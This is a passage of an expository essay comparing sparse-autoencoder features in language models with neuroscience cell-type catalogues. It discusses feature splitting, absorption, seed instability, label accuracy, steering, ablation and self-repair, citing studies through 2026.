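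Neuron types are more clearly separated in some parts of the brain than in others. Yao and colleagues found that the upper (dorsal) part of the mouse brain has relatively few types of neuron, which differ greatly from each other. The lower (ventral) part has more types, and these are more alike, so the count there presumably depends more on where the researchers draw the boundaries between types.

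They also tested the groups by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the cells and having a program assign them to types using the rest. The broad types were more reliable than the narrow ones, with the program putting 98% of the cells in a typical subclass back where they had come from, compared with 87% in a typical cluster.

That test only checks gene activity against gene activity. For a more independent check, Yao and colleagues measured the activity of 500 genes in intact slices of brain, where they could see each cell's position. Cells of one type tended to sit together in particular places. The first round of clustering had not used position, so this is good evidence that the types are more than a product of the sorting method. (The final adjustments did take position into account.)

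### Genes, shape, wiring and electrical behaviour

If gene-based types are real divisions of the brain, neurons of one type should also resemble each other in other ways. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which gene-based types matched the cells' shapes and electrical behaviour, but how well they match depends on how finely the types are divided. In a 2021 study, Federico Scala and colleagues measured gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour together in each of more than 1,300 neurons from the mouse motor cortex. The broad families differed clearly on all three, but within a family, shape and electrical behaviour changed gradually between neighbouring gene-based types, often with no clear boundary.

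Long-range wiring shows a similar pattern. In the same year, Hanchuan Peng and colleagues traced the complete branches of over 1,700 mouse neurons. The major groups by destination matched the major groups by gene activity, but finer differences in where neurons send their signals often did not match the finer gene-based types. A catalogue of 5,322 clusters may therefore be too fine for someone studying electrical behaviour, and too coarse or based on the wrong differences for someone studying wiring. Both problems are much smaller for the 34 classes.

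Even so, gene-based types are better supported than the false types on the 6502 chip, because these comparisons rely on measurements that were not used to define the types.

### Features that split and combine

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a flat list, without the levels of the mouse atlas. When Bricken and colleagues made their dictionary longer, three features replaced a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, and one of the three fired mainly on digits. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting would be harmless if longer dictionaries only added detail, as the mouse atlas's clusters add detail to its subclasses.

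In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and atomic (made of entries that can't be broken down further). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They also used two existing SAEs from another model.

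In their first experiment, they took features from a larger dictionary and added them to a smaller one. A feature that reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error increased instead, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, and the added feature duplicated it. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Features whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 were usually new.

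By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Where it is active, error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller SAE, but only 0.29 higher for the larger one. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete and lacks even some ordinary features.

Longer dictionaries have the opposite fault because some of their features each resemble several features in a shorter dictionary, as if training had merged them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for any coloured shape. A longer dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active at a time.

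The sparsity penalty is lower for the second list. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1, at right angles, and that both are present with strength 1. As two features, they incur a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. Their sum has length √2, so a single "blue square" direction of length 1 can reproduce it with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both lists reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the difference in penalty pushes training towards the list with less basic entries.

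To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary of 49,152 feature directions. The second SAE learned 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each original feature. The feature for Albert Einstein was split into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also closely resembled the features of a smaller dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

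This is strong evidence that many features are not atomic, but it does not show that they are nothing more than their pieces, because the shorter list accounted for only 55% of the variation among the feature directions. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. Researchers who make cortical maps in three sizes have in effect taken the same position.

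### Features with holes in them

A related fault, feature absorption, is harder to spot. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a general feature for women's names and a specific one for the name Lily. When the text mentions Lily, both should fire. But training can lower the penalty by building "woman's name" into the Lily feature, so that only the Lily feature has to fire. The general feature then fires for women's names except Lily.

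Anyone who sampled the text that activates the general feature would probably label it "women's names", and the label would be right almost every time. A researcher who later used the feature to find every mention of a woman would miss Lily and have no reason to suspect it. Grindrod describes one remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, whose features belong to groups nested like Russian dolls. During training, each smaller group has to rebuild the activation without the features outside it. This pushes the features in the smallest group to be general and reduces both absorption and the merging of features. The researcher still has to choose the number of groups and their sizes.

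### A different list from each run

An SAE starts training with random weights, set by a number called the seed. If the features were simply there to be found, the seed would make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order.

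The features come out in a different order each time, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them one to one so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. They ran it once on the directions the encoder reads and once on those the decoder writes. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold allows two directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees, which is still much closer than chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle.

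Dictionaries trained with two different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared just 30%. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

The features without partners were often easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted very well where it would fire. The most similar feature in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short strings of characters inside longer words. So a feature can have a clear, accurate label and still depend on the seed.

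Ease of description is therefore poor evidence that a unit is real. In a control experiment for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared in SAEs trained with a different random seed.

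Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the units are right, either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the reconstructions of an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those of the 500-million-token SAE, yet only 2% of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, SAEs will eventually learn the same features given more data. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features apart from their order, which nobody has shown for a real language model.

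### Where single features fail but their subspace recurs

To study what happens to features that fail to reappear across training runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they calculated how often a similar one appeared in the other runs. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the features had a match at least 95% of the time, and about a tenth had one at most 5% of the time. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models, layers and matching rules.

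The unstable features mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments. Switching off a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable features still followed a pattern. Together, those from one run occupied a limited part of the activation space, called a subspace, and those from other runs occupied nearly the same one. Two people who draw perpendicular axes on the same tabletop may choose different directions, but both have described the tabletop. Gerasimov and colleagues think that SAEs often do something similar, and built an artificial case to check that it is possible. They invented 100 features in 32 dimensions, confined 20 of them to a single plane, and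 trained SAEs on mixtures of all 100. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features nearly every time. They recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time, even though they partly recovered the plane itself.

If the explanation is right, some regions of a network's activity have no natural list of features, and a catalogue should enter the whole region as one unit. Gerasimov and colleagues note that they have shown one way for instability to arise, but not that every unstable feature arises that way. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable features take up about 60% of the 768 dimensions, and any two regions of that size must overlap. Placing a feature within such a large region is much less precise than identifying its direction.

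*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. It cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could work out details of an animal's task from the combined activity of many neurons, even after excluding every neuron that responded selectively. Someone who had catalogued only the selective neurons would not have known that the other neurons also carried this information.

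### What the features leave out

An SAE does not rebuild all of the activity it divides up. Gerasimov and colleagues report that eleven SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 accounted for between 83% and 90% of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much they vary from one input to another. No feature in the dictionary accounts for the remaining 10% to 17%.

Longer dictionaries reconstruct the activations more accurately, but with diminishing returns. Across the eight GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304. The first doubling cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%. They also replaced the original activations with each reconstruction and checked how well the model still predicted text. On a scale from 0 (activations wiped out) to 1 (activations intact), the shortest dictionary scored 0.915 and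 the longest 0.980. Wiping out a whole layer ruins the predictions, so even the 2% of that damage left by the longest dictionary may be noticeable.

Some of the remainder may be noise that the model never uses, but some is certainly information, because longer dictionaries keep revealing new features, such as the one for "make sure".

Reconstructing the activity accurately is also somewhat at odds with getting the same list of features twice. Gerasimov and colleagues' most repeatable SAE used the simple penalty λ Σ f. In it, 81% of the features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it accounted for only 83% of the variance. A TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the most active features (here 80), reached 90%, with half of its features stable and 12% unstable. Another design also reached 90%, with 60% stable and 4% unstable, so a better method can reduce the trade-off.

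### Units that recur

People who build catalogues can reasonably answer that, even if a system can be divided in many ways, researchers can keep the units that turn up again in a fresh sample and drop the others. The best example is the map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, in which an international group sorted almost 140,000 neurons into over 8,000 cell types. According to MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*, from a Cambridge laboratory that took part, the group compared this map with an earlier partial one and found that the wiring was highly consistent between animals. Some biologists had feared that each brain would be unique. Only about 0.5% of the neurons had developed with faulty wiring.

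Philipp Schlegel and colleagues, who did the sorting, built this test into their 2024 paper's definition of a cell type, which is a group of cells that each resemble cells in a different brain more closely than they resemble any other cell in their own. Comparing cells with those in a second brain removes the need to choose a threshold for similarity. A proposed type can also fail the test. Nearly all the neurons in the earlier map had a match by shape in the new one, but Schlegel and colleagues could not reliably find about a third of the cell types that the earlier researchers had proposed.

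This method works well for flies because a type often consists of very few cells, about 17 on average, and the same cells grow in every fly. It may not transfer easily to the mouse cortex, where types contain many more cells and lack sharp boundaries. MRC LMB notes that the fly now has nearly 50% more cell types than researchers had proposed for the mouse, whose brain is far more complex. At least part of the difference must come from the criteria, since researchers define fly types largely by shape and wiring and mouse types by gene activity.

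AI researchers can easily apply the same test by training more SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it accounted for almost as much of the variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Researchers can therefore get a repeatable dictionary if they first train several SAEs.

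A harder test is whether features recur in different models, as they would have to for the periodic table that Olah and colleagues hoped for. The evidence for this is more modest. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and others, who found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar across language models. That finding supports a common overall arrangement, but it is weaker evidence that individual features match. Recurrence is also limited as evidence because two runs of the same method share its biases. For example, the penalty favours "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", and it may do so in every run.

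### Whether a feature means anything on its own

Labelling each feature in a flat list separately assumes that each has a meaning by itself. Philosophers call this view atomism. The opposing view, holism, is that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions. Grindrod, a philosopher at the University of Reading, argues that language models fit holism and that the discovery of SAE features hasn't changed this.

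His case begins with how models store words. Each word corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions, and words with similar meanings lie near each other. On his account, a word's meaning lies in the pattern of distances rather than the exact position, since two models with entirely different spaces can treat a word in the same way if it has the same neighbours in both.

Features seem to offer an alternative, on which "king" may get its meaning from a sum of features such as masculine, royal and leader, whatever its neighbours are. An SAE can rebuild activations by adding features together, which looks like direct evidence for this view. Grindrod argues by analogy that being able to rebuild words from a set of pieces does not make those pieces parts of the words' meanings. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many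 of the strips would be identical, and we could rebuild many words by recombining them, but nobody would think that a strip was part of a word's meaning.

The analogy shows that successful reconstruction is not enough, but it is weaker against features with clear interpretations, which strips of paper lack. Grindrod therefore also looks at the features themselves. In the opening of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim", only four features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary contribute noticeably at the word "growing". The strongest is for forms of the verb "grow". The others are for words ending in -ing, words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The "grow" feature makes nearly all of the contribution, and it is more or less the word itself. Features from other dictionaries, such as one for air conditioning systems and one for video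 compression standards, are often too specific to be building blocks. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had 34 million features, far more than there are words, so nothing forced it towards a small set of basic meanings.

Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful items of the same standing as words, and belong in the same network of similarities, rather than being what word meanings are made of. He sees one difficulty for this view, which is that a network needs separate points, but features are directions in a continuous space, where a third direction always lies between any two. He answers that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between the directions for salt and air conditioning, so the meaningful directions are probably separate, or at least mostly so. This answer rests on intuition, and the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found are a reason to doubt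 it, because the choice of directions within those subspaces appears to be partly arbitrary.

Absorption gives some support to the holistic side. Whether the entry for women's names covers Lily depends on whether Lily has its own entry, so nobody can say exactly what the first entry means without checking the rest of the dictionary. An atomist can answer that this is a defect of SAEs, and that the model itself may well have a direction that covers all women's names. Experiments on single features give this answer some support. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude talked about the bridge constantly and even claimed to be it. Grindrod accepts that such features causally affect what the model writes, but notes that researchers usually have to push them well beyond their normal range to get a visible effect.

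## What a unit responds to and what it does

The label on the Golden Gate Bridge feature recorded which text activated it, while strengthening the feature tested how it affects the model's writing. Catalogue entries usually record only what a unit responds to, because that is easier to measure, but readers often assume the entry describes what the unit does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues compare how neuroscientists and AI researchers have drawn conclusions about what a unit does from what it responds to, and distinguish several claims that are easy to confuse. A language-model unit labelled "French" can illustrate the four that matter for a catalogue.

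1. The unit carries information about French. Someone who could see only its activity could tell, better than by guessing, whether the text was in French.
2. The model uses that information. Some later part of the computation would go differently if the unit's activity changed.
3. The unit plays a particular role. It might make French words more likely to come next, or it might trigger a translation into English.
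4. The unit's role is related to the roles of other units in a particular way. Several units might each detect French independently, for example, or they might all pass on the result of a single detector.

### Two small networks

A network can carry information without using it. Suppose that a network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which copy two different inputs, x₁ and x₂, and that its output is

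y = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂

Anyone can read x₁ from h₁ without error, but the weight from h₁ to the output is zero, so h₁ never affects the output. If each input is either 0 or 1 and the two agree 90% of the time, h₁ will also match the output 90% of the time and look like a likely cause of it. Trained networks rarely contain weights of exactly zero, but a later layer can be unaffected by a particular combination of activations in the same way.

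In the second network, both hidden units copy the same input x, which is never negative, and the output is the larger of the two:

y = max(h₁, h₂), with h₁ = h₂ = x

If x is 1, setting h₁ to zero leaves max(0, 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change. The same is true of setting h₂ to zero, but setting both to zero gives an output of 0. An experimenter who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that the network needs neither.

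The table compares this network with three others that also have h₁ = h₂. It shows the output of each after various interventions, when both units start at 1.

| Rule for the output | No intervention | Remove h₁ | Remove h₂ | Remove both | Double h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = h₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| y = h₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y = (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| y = max(h₁, h₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

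Recordings from the intact networks don't distinguish the four rules, because h₁, h₂ and y always have the same value. Removing both units doesn't either, but removing them one at a time does. In the last network, doubling h₁ changes the output although removing h₁ does not, so a unit can affect the output without being necessary for it.

### How features get their labels

When a language model labels an SAE feature from the passages that activate it, the label describes only the information the feature carries. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt explain in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) that the labelling model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, and it doesn't measure how the feature affects what its own model writes.

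Such labels are often too broad, even as descriptions of what features respond to. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested labels made by the method used at Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the features of open models. They took ten features from each of four layers in three language models. One test measured how well a label predicted a feature's activity on new text. A harder test checked whether a language model could use the label to write new text that activated the feature.

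The labels did moderately well on the first test, with accuracies between 0.52 and 0.70. Results on the second ranged from 0.75 in an early layer of one model to 0.09 in a late layer of another. One feature was labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", which fits "can't", "won't" and "don't". When Han and colleagues tried all three, the feature responded only to "can't". The passages that had activated it most strongly gave little indication of what would fail to activate it.

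SAGE is meant to produce better explanations. A language model proposes four explanations from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, and writes a sentence to test each one. Each sentence is run through the model under study, and the explanation is accepted, revised or rejected based on the feature's response. In the last layer tested of GPT-OSS-20b, SAGE raised accuracy on the writing test from 0.12 to 0.67. The gain was smaller elsewhere, and in one layer accuracy rose only from 0.12 to 0.23.

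Han and colleagues say that the writing test measures an explanation's "causal validity". The test does show that certain text activates the feature, which a correlation in existing text cannot show. But it does not measure what the feature does to the rest of the network. The unit in the first small network would get a perfect score on both tests, even though its outgoing weight is zero.

### Information that the brain may not use

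Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode information, that is, train a program to read it from recordings of brain activity. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for a way to check whether decoded information could guide a person's decisions. Their first experiment used fMRI scans of 15 people looking at 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals, plants, tools and other things. For each voxel (a small cube of tissue) in the scanned visual areas, they trained a classifier on the activity of nearby voxels to distinguish pictures of living things that can move from the other pictures.

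The classifier places a boundary between two groups of activity patterns. A picture is easier to classify the farther its pattern lies from the boundary. If the brain decides in a similar way, people should categorise pictures far from the boundary faster. Grootswagers and colleagues tested this by having 50 other people categorise the same pictures online as fast as they could.

The classifier could distinguish animate from inanimate objects at 11,745 voxels, spread throughout the object-recognition pathway. Its boundary predicted reaction times to animate objects at 6,410 voxels, and to inanimate objects at none. The classifier could distinguish faces from bodies at 10,661 voxels, but its boundary predicted reaction times to faces at only 226 and to bodies at none. It could distinguish humans from animals at 4,863 voxels, but its boundary predicted reaction times at none of them.

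A map of where category information can be decoded is therefore a poor guide to where that information is in a form that matches people's decisions. This does not prove that the brain ignores the information elsewhere. The people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task while the pictures appeared, the reaction times came from other people, and a real relationship may be too weak for fMRI to detect. Grootswagers and colleagues also say that a match with reaction times does not imply a causal link. *Decoding the Brain* describes a similar match, between a classifier's performance and people's, as relatively weak evidence that the brain uses the information.

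Hu and colleagues cite similar findings in language models. Models can represent grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, and how accurately researchers can read a property from a model is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on that property.

### What recordings leave open

It is tempting to think that enough recordings would solve the problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that in general they don't. The reason is the one that the four small networks illustrate. In all the recordings, h₁ equals h₂, so any multiple of their difference can be added to the rule for the output without changing a single observation:

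y = h₁ + t(h₂ − h₁)

With t = 0 this is the rule y = h₁, with t = 1 it is y = h₂, and with t = ½ it is the average of the two. If we remove h₁ while h₂ stays at 1, the output becomes t, which could be any number. The recordings therefore don't determine the size of the effect of removing h₁, or even whether the output will go up or down. Guo and colleagues' proof extends this to any intervention that moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which they never vary in the data. The proof applies to every statistic researchers might calculate from the recordings, so a better measure of correlation would not help.

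How much this matters depends on how varied the data are. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. The activations in such a group can differ in at most ten independent directions, but the activation space had many more dimensions. Almost all of a typical steering intervention therefore lay outside the directions the data covered. More prompts would cover more directions, but not necessarily the ones an experimenter wants to use.

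Anyone who has the model's weights can do better. The gradient ∇F gives the slope of the output F with respect to each activation, and a single backward pass through the network calculates it for one prompt. If an intervention changes the activations by Δ, its approximate effect is

effect ≈ average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by removing single features. When the removal had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted its direction 91% to 97% of the time. A regression of the output on the feature's activity did so only 17% to 35% of the time.

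Their example of the difference is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the answer. Removing the top feature made almost no difference. Removing the 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. They picked this example afterwards for its clear contrast, so the aggregate figures are better evidence.

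The gradient also has limits. As a slope, it is most reliable for small changes. In the max network, the output rises if h₁ rises a little but stays the same if h₁ falls, so no single slope describes both changes. The main difficulty for researchers who study real brains is that they cannot calculate a gradient, so they have to intervene physically.

### Steering a feature

Steering a feature means strengthening or weakening it while the model is writing. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have used steering partly to check labels, reasoning that if a feature is about coffee, strengthening it should make the model write about coffee. Ronge and colleagues tried this with published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. It worked well for one feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which responded to words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. When asked to continue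 the sentence "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos before steering and about coffee afterward.

Another feature, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but also responded to the word "coffin". It seems to detect the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues weakened it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model mentioned a coffin at once, while the altered one used "casket" and similar words instead. A third feature was supposed to detect exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but also responded to exposure in photography. Weakening it suppressed the word "exposure" in the context of photography as well.

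In the coffin example, what activated the feature is consistent with what changed when it was weakened, but the label is wrong. Someone who relied on the label to stop a model discussing coffee could make it worse at discussing funerals without knowing why.

The results also depended on which layer Ronge and colleagues steered and how strongly. Steering features in the middle layers worked best. In early layers, steering tended to make the model's writing chaotic, and in late layers it tended to do little. They used strengths from 2 to 20 in either direction. By their definition, a setting of −1 removes a feature's contribution, so the −20 used for "coffin" pushes the model far in the opposite direction. An effect at that setting shows that the feature can influence the output, but not how much it contributes without steering.

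Ronge and colleagues looked at a small number of features, which they describe as examples rather than a representative sample. Their findings show that a plausible label can be wrong in ways that matter, but not how often that happens.

### When removing a unit misleads

Removing a unit can help show what it normally contributes, but the result can be hard to interpret, as an experiment on zebra finches shows. An adult male sings a learned song that hardly varies. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and another area, Nif, sends it excitatory signals. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif with a drug in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become something like the babbling of young birds. The natural conclusion is that Nif helps to produce the song.

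When Otchy and colleagues permanently destroyed Nif in five birds, however, the birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. They hadn't sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song by practice.

To see what happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. The operation succeeded in four of eleven birds. HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. At first, some songs were badly degraded, and even when the birds sang recognisably, HVC's activity followed a different pattern from before. By the second day, the song was back to normal and HVC's pattern had largely recovered.

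Otchy and colleagues explain this with a computer model in which HVC is a chain of neuron groups, each setting off the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires when its total input reaches 1, and that it gets 0.8 from the previous group and 0.4 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 0.8, so the chain stops and the song breaks up. Many neurons adjust to a loss of input by becoming more excitable. If this one lowers its threshold to 0.7, the chain runs again. On this account, the pattern of the song is in HVC, and Nif's input kept HVC in its normal working range.

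They found a similar disagreement in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the timing, but rats that had lost that part permanently could still do the task. So an entry saying that a unit is "needed for" a behaviour may be true an hour after the unit stops working and false a week later. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, wasn't surprised by the difference. He said the brain operates on several timescales, so any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

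Silencing Nif made it look more important than it was, but removing part of a language model can make that part look less important than it was. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. When the researchers removed a head, later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The amount varied from one input to the next. Suppose that a head adds 2 points to the score of the right answer, and that removing it makes later parts add 1.4 points more than they otherwise would. The score drops by only 0.6, so the experimenter underestimates what the head had been doing. Unlike the birds' recovery, self-repair takes no time and involves no change to the network, because the later parts are responding to different input.

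A weak result from removing one unit is therefore ambiguous. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports suppressing eight features, one at a time, in a network that identifies aircraft. The network's answer never changed, even on the 50 images that activated each feature most. The features may matter little, or they may be like the two units in the max network, which could be tested by suppressing several at once.

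Researchers remove a unit by either setting its activity to zero or replacing it with its average, and this choice also matters. In the bird example, which uses invented numbers, a steady 0.4 from Nif would keep the chain running, so replacing Nif's activity with its average would do no harm, while setting it to zero would stop the song. If the two methods give different results, the unit may be supplying a steady background rather than information that changes from moment to moment.

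### From having an effect to having a role

We can know that a unit affects behaviour without knowing its role. Neuroscientists learned this from face cells, neurons in the visual system that respond far more to faces than to other things. According to some early theories, the brain recognises an object when a cell dedicated to it fires, and face cells seemed to fit this idea. Researchers later moved towards population codes, in which many cells carry the information jointly. Experiments with lesions, drugs and electrical stimulation then showed that face-selective neurons do contribute to the perception of faces. But as Hu and colleagues point out, these experiments didn't reveal what the cells compute.

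A face cell might compare what the animal sees with a stored face, or it might measure a property that all faces have to different degrees. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao tested these ideas in monkeys, using artificial faces described by 50 numbers for shape and appearance. They found that a typical cell's response followed one weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so two faces that looked quite different could produce the same response if their sums were equal. This is hard to explain if the cell is matching a stored face. "Face cell" correctly labels what such a neuron responds to, but "measures one dimension of a face" better describes its role. Because Chang and Tsao changed the pictures and not the cells, their experiment doesn't show what later areas do with the measurements.

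In a language model, researchers can study what a unit does by removing the same feature repeatedly and observing how the output changes. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this in Gemma-2-2B, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features each. They expected features to have two kinds of role. Some might be tied to a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in, while others might support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word.

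To find features of the second kind, they gave the model tasks that it could solve only by using the prompt. In one, the prompt links arbitrary sets of words to arbitrary answers, so that "smell" and "produce" together might mean "find". They kept features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts for a task, then tested whether these mattered by removing them all at once. With one SAE, removing nine features cut the model's accuracy on the word-linking task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was smaller with another SAE, where removing the five features they had found for a copying task left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the comparison features.

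They then took the features one at a time. Each time they removed a feature, they recorded how the scores of all the possible next words changed. These changes form a vector, which they scaled to length 1 so that only its direction counted. If v₁ to vₙ are the directions for n prompts, the average agreement between them is

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

C is 1 if the removal always shifts the scores in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the shifts are unrelated. A low value can also mean that the shifts fall into a few distinct groups or point in opposite directions, so those patterns were tested for separately.

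Of the 239 features found for tasks using the prompt, only three had effects in one consistent direction, three had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had widely scattered effects, and 159 fitted none of the categories. Features tied to facts about countries had somewhat more orderly effects. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had effects that varied along only a few directions, but only 25 out of 10,632 had effects in a single direction.

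These results are consistent with the copying features having a definite role. A feature that helps to copy a word has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effect on any particular word must vary for its role to stay the same. Its catalogue entry would have to describe an operation, such as "copy the word that came next last time", because neither the text that activates the feature nor a list of the words it promotes would reveal that role.

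Hoang and colleagues tested one layer of one model with at most 64 prompts per feature, and they don't extend their conclusions to the features that fitted no category. The scattered effects are consistent with a copying role, but an unreliable feature could produce them too. Researchers could tell the two apart by predicting which word should lose support in each prompt and then checking. Hu and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, in which researchers state the operation they think a unit performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

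### How roles fit together

Once researchers have some idea of what each unit does, they still need to know how the units depend on each other. Hu and colleagues give the example of a 2016 study of mice by Nuo Li and others. The mice had to wait a moment before making a movement. While they waited, neurons in ALM, an area at the front of each half of the brain, were active in a pattern that predicted the movement. Both halves showed this pattern, so a catalogue could correctly have given them the same entry, "prepares movement".

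That entry is compatible with at least three arrangements, which should produce different results when an experimenter briefly silences one half. If each half sustains its activity independently, the silenced half has nowhere to recover its pattern from. If neither half can sustain its activity without the other, silencing one should disrupt both. If each half can sustain its activity alone but also helps the other recover, the silenced half should get its pattern back from the other.

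Li and colleagues found that after they silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern didn't return before the end of the delay. After they cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, each half could maintain the activity on its own. These results support the third arrangement. It resembles the max network, in which either unit is enough, except that in the mouse one half can also restore the other's activity.

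Silencing one half, without the other experiments, could have suggested that it was unimportant, since the preparation survived. Silencing both halves at once showed that the area matters, but could not have shown by itself that either half is sufficient. The combined result is a fact about the pair, so a catalogue with one entry per unit has no obvious place for it.

### NeuroCogMap, an atlas of a language model

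In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) built one of the most ambitious catalogues of this kind so far, modelled on functional maps of the brain. Most of their analysis concerns Gemma-2-2B. They ran the model on many tasks and grouped SAE features that responded to similar ones. They call each group a parcel, the term brain mappers use for a region. They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which did best on a score that combined the quality of the groups, the quality of their descriptions and how little they overlapped. They then linked the parcels to capabilities, such as understanding language, and arranged the capabilities in four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application.

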